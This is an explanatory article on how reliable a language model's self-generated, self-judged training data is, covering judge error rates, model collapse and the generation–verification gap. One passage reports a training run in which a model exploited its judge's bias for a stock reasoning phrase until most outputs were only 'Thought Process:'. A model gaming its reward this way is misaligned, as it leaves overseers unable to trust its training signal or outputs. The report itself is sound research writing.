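# How reliable is training data that a model generates and judges itself?

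## How a model makes and grades its own training data

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting the next word across a very large body of human writing. Developers then train it further on examples of the behaviour they want, such as a question with a good answer, a conversation that goes well, or a program that runs. For years, people wrote most of these examples or ranked the model's attempts, but models now do much of this work. A model can write practice problems, answer them, select the answers it judges to be good, and learn from those. Self-generated data means training examples that come from the model that will learn from them, or from a close copy of it.

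*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for replacing human examples and feedback with a model's own. Expert-written examples are scarce and expensive, and human feedback may carry too little information to improve a model that is already close to human ability in a field. Neither reason shows that the model's data and judgments are accurate. A model that has learned a wrong drug dose can write that dose into an answer and then, as the judge, pass the answer as correct. This is a shared error, a mistake that the answering model makes and the judge accepts because both have the same blind spot.

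### The loop in five steps

One cycle of generating data, judging it and training on it is a round. Suppose a shop wants its model to handle refund requests.

1. The model poses a task. It invents a customer whose kettle arrived broken and who has lost the receipt. Outside information can enter here as human-written seed examples, as logs of real requests, or as real documents that the model rewrites into exercises.
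2. A simulated partner, which is a model playing the other side of the conversation, replies as the customer. Yang and colleagues describe "self-chat", in which one model writes both the user's lines and the assistant's. Real transcripts or a real order record can constrain the part, or a person can play it. Tasks with one question and one answer skip this step.
3. The model answers, usually several times, so that there is something to choose between. A search engine, a calculator or the shop's actual refund policy can supply facts that the model lacks.
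4. A judge scores, ranks or accepts the answers. It may be the same model with different instructions. If it gives written feedback, which the model then uses to revise the answer, it is a critic. An outside check at this step is information the model did not produce that decides whether an answer is right, such as a program run, a known diagnosis or a human label.
5. The model trains on what survives. Developers can mix in human-written examples here, and can test the new version on problems with known answers before the next round begins.

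Repeated training with no outside check and no fresh human data is a closed loop. Many systems are closed at some steps and open at others, and the effect of an opening depends on the step. A real refund request at step 1 makes the task realistic but doesn't stop the judge from approving a wrong reply. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, ranks the possible checks at step 4, with proof checkers first, then program tests, learned judges and finally the model's own confidence. Chen, Wang and Qu observe that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows the same order. This is their interpretation of a young literature, most of it from 2026, and no single experiment compares all four checks.

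### Three ways to train on the result

Fine-tuning shows the model a prompt and an answer, then adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make that answer more likely. It treats every answer in the training set as correct, even if the answer is wrong. An answer treated as correct because the model produced or preferred it is called a pseudo-label.

Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked better and one worse, and shifts the model towards the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the older method, in which developers first train a separate reward model to predict the preferences. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization skip that step and train the model directly on the pairs.

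In reinforcement learning, the model tries something and receives a score, and training adjusts it to score higher next time. A common version samples a group of answers to one question, has a checker score them, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, that this procedure amplifies any answers the checker accepts, including wrong ones.

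### From board games to language models

Self-play is training in which one model, or copies of it, takes all the roles that produce the training data. Its best-known early successes came in board games. TD-Gammon, a neural network, learned backgammon by choosing the moves for both sides. As Tesauro recounts in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), it began with random weights, and its first games could last thousands of moves. At each position the network estimated who would win. Training adjusted each estimate towards the next one, and the last estimate towards the actual result. After 200,000 games, with only the raw board as input, the network matched an earlier program that had learned from expert games. A later version with some hand-designed features lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games.

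Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe a Go program that started from random play and trained for three days by playing against itself. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that the program's successor, AlphaZero, reached superhuman play in chess and shogi with no knowledge of either game except the rules.

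All of these programs produced their own data and graded their own positions, but the rules of the game determined who had won. That result was available at the end of every game without extra work, and it eventually corrected any estimate that was badly off.

The first language-model versions also used an outside check. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave a model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) a set of questions with known answers and about ten examples of written-out reasoning. The model wrote reasoning for each question. The researchers kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it and repeated the process. Where the model failed, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the model scored 72.5%, against 73.0% for a model 30 times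 larger that had trained on the answers alone. The answer key served the same purpose as the rules of Go, but it was less strict. Each question has five options, so a blind guess has a one-in-five chance of being right, and when it is, the reasoning written with it goes into the training set too.

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, used no answer key. They started from 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written, and had GPT-3 produce new instructions, inputs and answers. Simple filters removed malformed items and any instruction worded too much like one already in the pool, leaving 52,445 instructions. One of the researchers then checked 200 of them by hand and found that 92% described a valid task, but only 58% came with a correct and acceptable answer. Fine-tuning on the data still raised GPT-3's score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, on a scale that measures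 word overlap with reference answers. InstructGPT, which had learned from human-written examples, scored 40.8.

The data helped a lot despite its many wrong answers because even a wrong answer showed GPT-3 what an answer looks like. Before this training, the model mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should. The result is therefore good evidence that self-generated data can teach a model the form of an answer, but much weaker evidence that it can teach facts.

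### Why an essay has no referee

Later work had models invent problems as well as solve them, an approach that *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) traces to AlphaZero. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026) notes that most of this work has stayed in programming and mathematics because those fields have automatic checkers.

Essays have no single correct answer to check against, and neither do properties such as tone, politeness or creativity. Two good essays on the same subject may have hardly a sentence in common, so comparing an essay with a reference answer shows little about its quality. Conversations are also hard to grade because the quality of a reply depends on what the other person meant and does next, and in simulation a model supplies both. A simulated customer who gratefully accepts a refund offer may not behave like any real customer. Some outcomes, such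 as whether a patient got better, do show whether a reply was good, but they are known only months later, outside the training run.

A program can still check some parts of a conversation, such as whether the diagnosis at the end of a simulated consultation matches the one in the case record. Developers use a model to judge the rest. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises its own replies against written principles, and in Self-Rewarding Language Models, it scores them. In the medical system AMIE, a model plays doctor, patient and critic.

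### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call such data reliable, or unreliable, may mean any of three properties, and a dataset can have one without the others.

The plainest is that the labels are correct: most answers marked right are right. By this measure the Self-Instruct data was poor.

Self-grading also relies on the judge not sharing the answerer's errors. Two judges may accept the same number of wrong answers, one at random and the other always on the same topic. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking difficult mathematics step by step, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of wrong steps in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. But all three models in the comparison, including Claude Sonnet 4, found Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes the easiest to spot, so whether a model was judging its own work does not fully explain the results.

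When a model trains by playing against itself, both sides can share an error that persists even if every game is scored correctly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attack that builds a ring-shaped group of stones to beat KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. One of the researchers learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without computer help. KataGo's developers added such positions to its training, yet *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new version of the attack won 65% of its games against a retrained KataGo, in positions a human handles easily. Every training game had been scored correctly under the rules of Go, but both sides probably had the same blind spot, so self-play seldom produced a game whose result would have exposed it.

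The last property is variety. Fifty thousand correct solutions to one easy sum would teach a model almost nothing. Tesauro saw this risk early. He thought the dice in backgammon had helped TD-Gammon by forcing it into new positions, and warned that in a game without dice, a program trained by self-play might settle on a "horrible strategy" that works only against itself. Loss of variety is also one form of model collapse, in which models trained on model output over repeated rounds lose accuracy or variety, starting with rare cases.

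### What a judge adds in one round

For correct labels, the effect of a judge comes down to a short formula. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right before any judging. Let t be the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it passes as right. The share of correct answers in the data that survives, its precision, is

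precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The numerator is the number of right answers the judge accepts, and the denominator is the total number of answers it accepts. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts 90% of those, or 54. The value of the fraction then depends on how many of the 40 wrong answers the judge also accepts.

| False acceptance rate f | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share correct after judging |
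|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| 80% | 54 | 32 | 63% |
| 90% | 54 | 36 | 60% |

In the last row, the judge discards ten answers without improving the data. Judging multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, where t is the rate at which the judge accepts right answers and f is the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The data therefore improves only if t is greater than f, and gets worse if f is greater than t. A judge that approves 90% of right answers doesn't improve the data if it also approves 90% of wrong ones.

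Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same break-even point in reinforcement learning. They trained a small model to write Python programs and corrupted the rewards by set amounts. Accuracy on new problems rose when t was larger than f and fell when t was smaller. In their mathematical model, progress stopped when the two rates were equal.

The share of wrong answers that real judges pass, f, varies widely. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model judge that passed 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics test and rejected 16.2% of right ones. With p at 60%, data filtered by that judge would be 79% correct. They also cite a judge whose rejection of wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the answering model got stronger, so f rose from 32% to 83%. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) likewise found, across 15 models, that stronger models make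 mistakes that are harder to catch.

So p and f tend to rise together, which can cancel much of the gain from using a better model. With t at 90%, a weaker model with p at 60% and f at 32% produces data that is 81% correct. A stronger model with p at 80% and f at 83% also produces data that is 81% correct, so its judge adds only one percentage point. When a model filters its own answers by its own judgement, the resulting improvement is called the generation–verification gap.

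The formula does not show which wrong answers remain. Suppose that 20 of the 40 wrong answers are careless slips, of which the judge passes 10%, and 20 come from a blind spot it shares with the generator, of which it passes 90%. Then f averages 50%, and 20 wrong answers remain alongside the 54 right ones, for a precision of 73%. A judge that passed half of all wrong answers at random would have the same precision. But with the first judge, 18 of the 20 remaining wrong answers come from the shared blind spot, so the next version of the model trains repeatedly on the same mistake.

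That difference matters in training. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that in training runs on programming tasks with artificial noise in the rewards, raising both error rates from 5% to 30% lowered the best test score only from 0.89 to 0.87. By contrast, Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the judge tended to approve any answer that opened with a stock phrase of reasoning. The model learned to exploit this tendency, and 94% of its outputs came to contain only the phrase "Thought Process:".

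Different kinds of evidence inform different terms in the formula. Audits of generated data against human labels or known answers estimate p before judging and precision after it. Tests that give a judge answers of known correctness measure t and f, but they can reveal shared errors only if they include the judge's own answers. Studies of simulated patients and users help show whether any of these figures would hold with real people. Variety has no term in the formula, so it needs its own measurements, along with experiments that retrain models over many rounds. Mathematical results show how p, t and f would change from round to round under stated assumptions, and controlled training experiments test whether cleaner data produces a better model. Trials with patient actors and patients test a finished system as a whole, so a good or bad result can't be traced to any one term.

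## What happens when models are retrained on unjudged output

If a developer leaves out the judge, each new version trains on everything the last one generated. If no outside information enters either, the best the new version can do is copy the old one. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) derives this from the usual training objective for language models, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the text in its training set. When that text comes from an earlier model, the penalty is smallest for an exact copy of that model, so perfect training would leave accuracy unchanged. Actual training uses a finite sample, so the copy is never exact, and over many rounds the errors build up into model collapse.

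### How copying loses rare cases and spread

A model can be as simple as a table of frequencies. It generates 100 patient records, and the frequencies in those records become the next model's table. If a disease has a frequency of 1% in the first table, each record lacks it with probability 0.99, so all 100 lack it with probability 0.99^100, or 37%. The next table then gives the disease a probability of zero, and no later model can produce it. If the disease does appear, it may by chance appear once or three times, and the next round starts from that frequency. After two rounds, the chance that the disease has disappeared is 53%.

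Averaged over many runs, the disease keeps its 1% share, because the few runs in which it spreads offset the many in which it disappears. Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) prove in *Lost in Retraining* that one category eventually takes over in this kind of model, and that each category's chance of doing so equals its starting share. The disease therefore vanishes in 99 runs out of 100, and in the remaining run every patient has it.

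A larger sample slows the loss of common items but does little for the rarest ones. An item's chance of being absent depends on how many times it is expected to appear in the sample. An item expected once has a 37% chance of being absent, whether the sample holds 100 records or a trillion words. Unlike a frequency table, a neural network generalises, so it may still produce a fact that its latest training set lacked. But nothing in a closed loop would restore that fact to its correct rate.

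The other basic mechanism shrinks the spread of measurements such as blood pressure. Suppose a Gaussian (a bell curve) is fitted to 100 measurements by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those measurements most probable. Each round then draws 100 values from the latest fitted curve and fits a new curve to them. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. That mean lies closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the fitted variance is on average only (n − 1)/n of the true variance for n measurements. With n = 100, each round keeps 0.99 of the variance on average, and 100 rounds keep 0.99^100, again 37%. The median run keeps only about 13%, because a few runs that keep much more variance raise the average.

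Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n to remove this bias. The average variance then stays constant, but almost every run still collapses, because a variance that falls by 10% and then rises by 10% ends up 1% lower. After 100 rounds, the median run keeps about 36% of its original variance. The fitted mean also drifts, because each refit moves it by a small random step. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, treat recursive training in general as a random walk of this kind. Larger samples shorten the steps, and the paper proves that under mild conditions the sample must keep growing from round to round to prevent collapse.

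### The experiment that made collapse famous

The best-known test is in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). It found that training indiscriminately on model output causes irreversible defects, with the rare parts of the original data disappearing first. The effect appeared in language models, image generators and mixtures of Gaussians.

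For the language test, they fine-tuned OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, fine-tuned the next version on that, and so on. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text it has not seen, first rose, then fell back, and settled between 12.5% and 50% above that of the first model. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), a critique of the collapse literature, recounts these numbers from an earlier version of the paper. The first model would have given most of the later output a high probability, but it would never have produced some of it. In the ninth round, a prompt about church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

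This is good evidence that a small model degrades when it trains only on its predecessor's text, but weaker evidence of a runaway decline, because the error levelled off. Finite sampling was only one of the causes. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025), which follows the OPT-125M design for its single-model runs, lists two more that the original researchers identified: the model may be unable to represent the real distribution, and training may not find the best fit. A larger sample does not fix either problem.

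### Replacing old data or keeping it

In the OPT-125M design, each round's text replaced the text before it. Keeping the old data changes the result greatly. Estimating a single number, such as the average height in a population, is enough to show why.

Let the expected squared error after one round of real data be 1. If each new batch comes from the latest estimate and replaces the old data, each new estimate equals the last one plus a fresh error of the same size, so the expected squared error after t rounds is t. If the developer instead keeps every batch and averages over the whole pool, the batch from round t makes up only 1/t of the pool. Its error has weight 1/t and adds 1/t² to the expected squared error. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

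| Rounds | New synthetic data replaces old | Replaced, but batch grows each round | All data kept, real data only in round 1 | All data kept, every batch real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 | 0.01 |

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) proved the corresponding result for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation between inputs and an output. Earlier work had shown that test error grows in proportion to the number of rounds when new data replace the old. They proved that the error stays below a fixed bound when data accumulate, however many rounds follow. If the old data are discarded but the synthetic batch grows each round, the error still rises with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

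They tested the idea on language models with 9 to 125 million parameters. The first training set was TinyStories, a collection of children's stories, and each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. The next model started from scratch and trained either on the new stories alone or on all the collections together. Under replacement, error on test stories rose with every model size they tried, and by the eighth round one story contained "Grandma's possibilitant". With accumulation, error stayed level or fell. A control run gave the replacement models as much synthetic text as the accumulating ones had in total. They still got worse, though more slowly, so quantity alone does not explain the difference. (The "real" stories in this experiment were themselves the work of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. That doesn't matter for the comparison, which needs only a fixed target.)

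Results for other kinds of data were less clear-cut. Error stayed roughly constant over eight rounds for a model of molecular shapes. For generated faces, error still rose under accumulation, though much more slowly, and the faces lost details such as glasses.

Accumulation keeps the error bounded, but in this setting the synthetic data don't improve the estimate. In the table, accumulation ends with an error of 1.63, while using only the first real batch would give an error of 1. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) proves this for averages under almost any distribution. When all later data are synthetic, averaging them in with equal weight gives a worse estimate than using the first round alone.

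Accumulation doesn't always work either. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, study maximum likelihood when synthetic data are added to the original set. Under standard assumptions, collapse is avoidable even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. But they also construct cases, without some of those assumptions, in which models collapse arbitrarily fast even though the original data stay in the training set. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, describe a more practical failure. In genetics, researchers often choose a few promising variables out of thousands before they fit a model. If they base that choice on model-written labels, they may drop a gene that matters, and the final model can't recover it. More data help only if the right genes still rank first when researchers use the combined labels.

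Dohmatob and colleagues reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). As Schaeffer and colleagues quote them, collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. Xie and Hu's survey, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), adds that even a small synthetic share can cause collapse and that larger models tend to amplify the effect. These findings don't contradict the bounded-error result, because the two comparisons are different. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether error grows without limit, and the error of 1.63 in the table is acceptable by that test. Dohmatob and colleagues compare a model with one trained only on real data, and by that standard 1.63 is far worse than 0.01.

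The developer chooses which setting applies to a self-training loop. STaR, for instance, built a new training set each round but always restarted from the original model. A loop that fine-tunes the latest version on only the latest output lacks two safeguards, keeping earlier data and restarting from the original model.

### How much fresh real data is enough?

Published estimates of how much real data is needed range from one real example per round to thousands for every synthetic example. They differ mostly because the results guarantee different things.

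Jangjoo and colleagues find the smallest requirement for real data. They study exponential families, a class of simple statistical models that includes the Gaussian and the Poisson distribution for counts. In several of these models, adding one real data point each round prevents collapse, however large the synthetic sample is. One real point among a million has very little influence, but a sample that large also produces very little random drift, and both shrink together as the sample grows. The researchers checked their theory by simulating a simple model of magnetism for ten million rounds.

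The guarantee is weak, however. Suppose a Poisson model describes a patient's seizures, with a true average of two a month. Without real data, the fitted average eventually reaches zero, and the model generates only seizure-free months from then on. With one real observation per round, the formula implies that the fitted average doesn't get stuck at zero but keeps fluctuating around two, with a standard deviation of one. Jangjoo and colleagues also found that a prior, a mathematical preference for certain parameter values, could replace the real data point in the magnetism model but not in the Poisson model. They caution that large neural networks operate in a very different regime from the one they analysed.

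Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, aim for something stronger, namely that the model approaches the true distribution. In what they call contaminated recursive training, every round adds fresh real data and fresh synthetic data to a growing pool, in a fixed proportion. Let r be the real share of each new batch. Let p describe how fast the model learns from purely real data, so that its error shrinks like n^(−p) with n examples. They prove that after t rounds the error shrinks at least as fast as

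t^(−min(p, r))

apart from a logarithmic factor when p and r are equal. If r is larger than p, synthetic data do not slow the rate of learning. Below that point the real share sets the pace, and this switch is the phase transition in their result.

Learning can be very slow when the real share is below the switch point. For many simple problems p is 1/2, which puts the switch at a real share of one half. With a real share of 60%, halving the error then takes four times as many rounds. With a real share of 10%, the formula gives 2^10, or about a thousand times as many. For averages, Amin and colleagues derived upper and lower limits that also change at one half, so the slowdown in that case is a real effect and not just a loose bound. They also show that the usual method of choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the pooled data can stop improving once more than half of the new labels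 are synthetic. Other algorithms continue to learn at any level of contamination, given unlimited computation.

Wang, Niu and Li tested their prediction on a pretrained language model with 125 million parameters. For 50 rounds they fine-tuned it on about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) of Wikipedia text, its own output, or a mixture. With no real text, variety fell almost to zero and the model got steadily worse at predicting unseen text. With 10% real text, variety held up and the model's predictions kept improving. However, the experiment had no run with the same small amount of real text and no synthetic text, so the real text alone may explain these results. Wang, Niu and Li also acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly cover cross-entropy, the objective used to train language models.

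The proof assumes that the fresh real data are accurate. If their source has a constant bias, the model converges on that bias at the same speed. For example, if a hospital's records left out patients who could not afford treatment, a model trained on those records would leave them out too.

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, worked out how long old errors last in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. If a share r of each round's training data is fresh, the contribution of an error made m rounds ago is multiplied by (1 − r)^(2m), provided that each round's error is small. After ten rounds, about 12% of an error's effect remains with 10% fresh data, and about a millionth remains with 50%. But new errors enter in every round, and if they never become small, the model never reaches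 the true distribution.

In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) object to earlier estimates that used ordinary straight-line distance between probability distributions. This distance can be small even when two distributions have no outcome in common. For example, if two distributions over 10,000 outcomes are each spread evenly over a different half, the straight-line distance between them is only 0.02. The Fisher–Rao distance depends on how much two distributions overlap, so it is at its maximum in this case, however many outcomes there are. With the Fisher–Rao distance, the amount of human data in their guarantee grows steeply as the rarest outcome becomes rarer.

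The paper presents this ratio as the minimum rate of human data needed, but the theorem proves only that it is sufficient. If the rarest outcome has a probability of 1% and the model samples at its normal setting, the formula requires more than 20,000 human examples per synthetic one. Yet under the paper's own equation, a model at that setting drifts back to the human distribution at any positive ratio, as long as training is accurate. So the figure is not a practical guide to how much human data to use, and it doesn't conflict with the stable runs at 10%.

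### Is decline unavoidable without outside input?

Hackaday's *Why Model Collapse In LLMs Is Inevitable With Self-Learning* reported that, in a mathematical model by Zenil and colleagues, decline sets in whenever external input is reduced. The current version of their paper corrects an earlier requirement for a lasting minimum share of outside data, which it calls too strong.

If each round mixes some real data into the model's distribution, and sampling error is ignored, the total correction over all rounds determines how much of the original error remains. If the real share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the shares fall towards zero but their sum is infinite, and the original error disappears. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and half of the original error remains for ever. With finite samples, the sample size must also grow fast enough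 to keep random drift small compared with the correction.

Only a narrower version of the original claim holds. A model that repeatedly replaces its data with N of its own samples loses on average a fraction 1/N of its diversity per round, measured as the chance that two random outputs differ. Zenil and colleagues state that this result describes neutral resampling, not neural networks in general. They also count many things besides human text as outside input, including the rules of Go, proof checkers and failed experiments. Selecting data, whether with such a check or with a model as judge, requires a separate mathematical analysis.

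A model can also get outside information indirectly, through other models. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) analyses groups of models that train on each other's output. In this analysis, a model avoids collapse if the data from every model it learns from traces back, directly or through others, to a stable source. Having one stable source isn't enough. In the paper's example, a model that learns from both a stable source and a model trained only on its own output collapses along with the latter. A frozen model counts as stable because it never changes, which helps to explain why a small model can learn well from a larger one's output. But the small model can still pick up the larger one's fixed mistakes, because a stable source isn't necessarily correct.

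### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Much of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions, some of which conflict. Their list includes the papers above, work by Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) on image generators, and *A Tale of Tails* by Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) on scaling laws, the regular rates at which error falls as training data grow.

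| What counts as collapse | Results that use it |
|---|---|
| A catastrophic rise in error on real data | *Strong Model Collapse* |
| Any rise in error compared with training on real data alone | *Strong Model Collapse*; Alemohammad and colleagues |
| Error that grows without limit | Gerstgrasser and colleagues |
| Variance that shrinks to zero | The refitted Gaussian; Jangjoo and colleagues |
| A change in the scaling law | *A Tale of Tails* |
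| Distinct groups in the data merge or vanish | Alemohammad and colleagues |
| Rare cases disappear | The 1% disease; Shumailov and colleagues |
| Output appears that real data would never contain | The later rounds of OPT-125M |

Whether a model has collapsed can depend on how collapse is defined. Alemohammad and colleagues retrained a generator of faces and saw its error double by the fifth round and then level off. They called this collapse because their definition included any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and concluded that the model had not collapsed, because the error had stopped growing. The OPT-125M result is just as ambiguous. The model's error levelled off, so it did not collapse in the sense of error growing without limit, but it produced text unlike anything the first model would write.

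When a model writes its own training data, the loss of rare cases is probably the most important definition of collapse, because average error can hide it. Rare cases can also disappear long before total collapse. In the frequency-table model, an item expected to appear once in the sample can vanish in the first round. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the expected number of rounds until only one category is left in this model is proportional to the sample size times the initial entropy, a measure of variety. They estimate that with datasets as large as the web, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

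### Machine-written text in the wild

Model output is getting into places where future models will learn from it. In February 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the company's models produced about 100 billion words a day, which Schaeffer and colleagues put at a thousandth of all the words people produce. That figure is nearly three years old, and it counts everything the models wrote, whether or not it was published or used for training. Wang, Niu and Li cite studies that found machine-written text on Wikipedia and in scientific papers. Wu and colleagues cite evidence of it in benchmark datasets and in the work of people paid to label data. The evidence about labelling complicates the use of fresh human data as a remedy, since a developer who pays for human labels may get labels generated by a model.

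None of this shows that deployed models have collapsed. Older human text remains on the web, and training sets have been growing, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Meta's first Llama model to 15 trillion for Llama 3. People also choose and edit much of what they publish, which the theorems on unjudged data leave out. Successive commercial models differ in size, data and training method, so to attribute a decline to synthetic text, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without it and compare them on the same rare cases.

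Odd behaviour in one product can't replace that comparison. Around April 2026, ChatGPT began mentioning goblins often enough that users noticed, and OpenAI reported that mentions had increased by more than 3,800% in some settings. Although some commentators called this model collapse, a verbal habit alone isn't enough to identify the cause, because preference training can narrow a model's output without any retraining on its own text.

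Medicine is a more worrying case, because a small synthetic dataset would lose rare diseases. Wu and colleagues note that developers already use synthetic health records where the real ones are incomplete or private. The conditions for collapse could therefore arise, but this is not evidence that collapse has happened. Testing for it would mean retraining a model over several rounds and checking each version against real patients' records, with rare diagnoses counted separately. Schaeffer and colleagues expect synthetic web text to cause a similar loss of some rare data, without a catastrophic rise in average error. They do not know how much will be lost or how fast.

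## What the mathematics says once a judge selects the data

Retraining on unjudged output can at best preserve what a model already has. A judge changes the mix of answers the next version trains on, but if the model is its own judge, it isn't obvious where improvement could come from.

### Can a model learn from itself?

The usual objection rests on the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. Suppose a model M learned about the world W from its training data, and now produces output Y with no further contact with the world. Then

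I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; M)

where I(W; Y), the mutual information, measures how much Y reduces uncertainty about W. Rewriting, grading or filtering Y can't raise it above what M already contained. A model that never saw the result of a drug trial can't discover it by discussing the trial with itself.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept the theorem but reply that a model may have the knowledge needed for an answer and still rarely produce it. Judging can be easier than answering. For example, solving a sudoku requires searching through many possibilities, while checking a finished grid requires only one look at each row, column and box. If a model makes many attempts and can recognise the good ones, training on those adds no new knowledge about the world, but it teaches the model to do in one attempt what used to take many.

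The reply depends on the model being able to identify its good answers, and sometimes it can't. In *Beyond Model Collapse*, Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices. Its ordinary answer was within 1% of the truth for 20% of matrices. When it kept 50 candidate answers, at least one was that close for 60% of matrices, although 50 guesses are more likely than one to include a lucky guess. But the candidate the model rated most probable was that close for only 19% of matrices, so selecting by the model's own rating did not improve accuracy.

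The reply also does not cover facts the model never learned, or shared errors such as a wrong drug dose that the model both writes and approves.

### Where the gap between judging and answering appears

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the idea into a measurable quantity. Let J be the average score of a set of answers, such as the share that are correct. For a generator G and a verifier V, the generation–verification gap is

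gap(G, V) = J(G's answers after V filters them) − J(G's answers)

In self-improvement, G and V are the same model. For a single question and a judge that accepts or rejects, the one-round filtering formula gives

gap = p(1 − p)(t − f) / (pt + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of answers that are right, and t and f are the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong ones. The gap is zero if p is 0 or 1, because the judge then has nothing to choose between. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room for improvement, here 1 − p. With p at 60%, t at 90% and f at 30%, the gap is 22 percentage points and the relative gap is 55%.

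They measured the gap on several families of models from 2023 and 2024, with up to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer once. Most medium and large models showed a positive gap on two mathematics tests, GSM8K (school word problems) and the harder MATH. The Qwen-2 family's results on trivia questions were very different from its results on 4-by-4 sudoku.

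| Qwen-2 model size | Trivia: accuracy | Trivia: gap, better of two cut-offs | Sudoku: accuracy | Sudoku: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 13.9% | 0.04 points | 0.6% | 0.04 points |
| 7 billion | 29.1% | 0.79 points | 2.1% | −0.07 points |
| 72 billion | 41.5% | 0.28 points | 8.8% | 17.0 points |

On trivia, judging added almost nothing at any model size. A model that doesn't know who wrote a book has no separate way to check a guess. Giving the correct dose of a drug is much more like answering a trivia question than solving a sudoku, so this is the more worrying result for medical training data.

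Sudoku solutions are easy to check, as the theory requires, yet only the models with around 70 billion parameters benefited. Song and colleagues suggest that smaller models couldn't carry out the check because they had seen plenty of mathematics being marked during training but little sudoku being checked.

The relative gap grew steadily with the computing power used in a model's original training, at least when the model reasoned before giving a score. The absolute gap did not, since better models have less room to improve. For nearly all judging methods, the smallest models had no gap on the mathematics tests. The boundary isn't sharp, though, because a Qwen-2 model with half a billion parameters gained 3.4 points in a separate comparison with tuned cut-offs. When the researchers used different models as generator and judge, the gap rose with the judge's ability and fell with the generator's.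 These sizes are a poor guide to which current models can judge themselves, but the reason for the contrast between facts and puzzles doesn't depend on when the models were built.

### Sharpening: more of what the model already prefers

In Huang and colleagues' mathematical account, training a model on answers that it generates and judges itself "sharpens" the model, moving probability towards the answers it already rates highest. The rating can come from a judging prompt or a majority vote, but their theorems use the simplest choice, the probability the model gives to the whole answer.

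A model writes one word at a time, so it may not produce the answer to which it assigns the highest probability. Suppose it starts an answer with "A" 60% of the time and "B" 40% of the time. Three equally likely continuations follow "A", so each of those complete answers has a probability of 20%. Only one continuation follows "B", so that answer has a probability of 40%. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely word at each step, starts with "A" and misses the most likely answer. Huang and colleagues prove that once training raises the probability of the most likely answer above 50%, greedy decoding always finds it.

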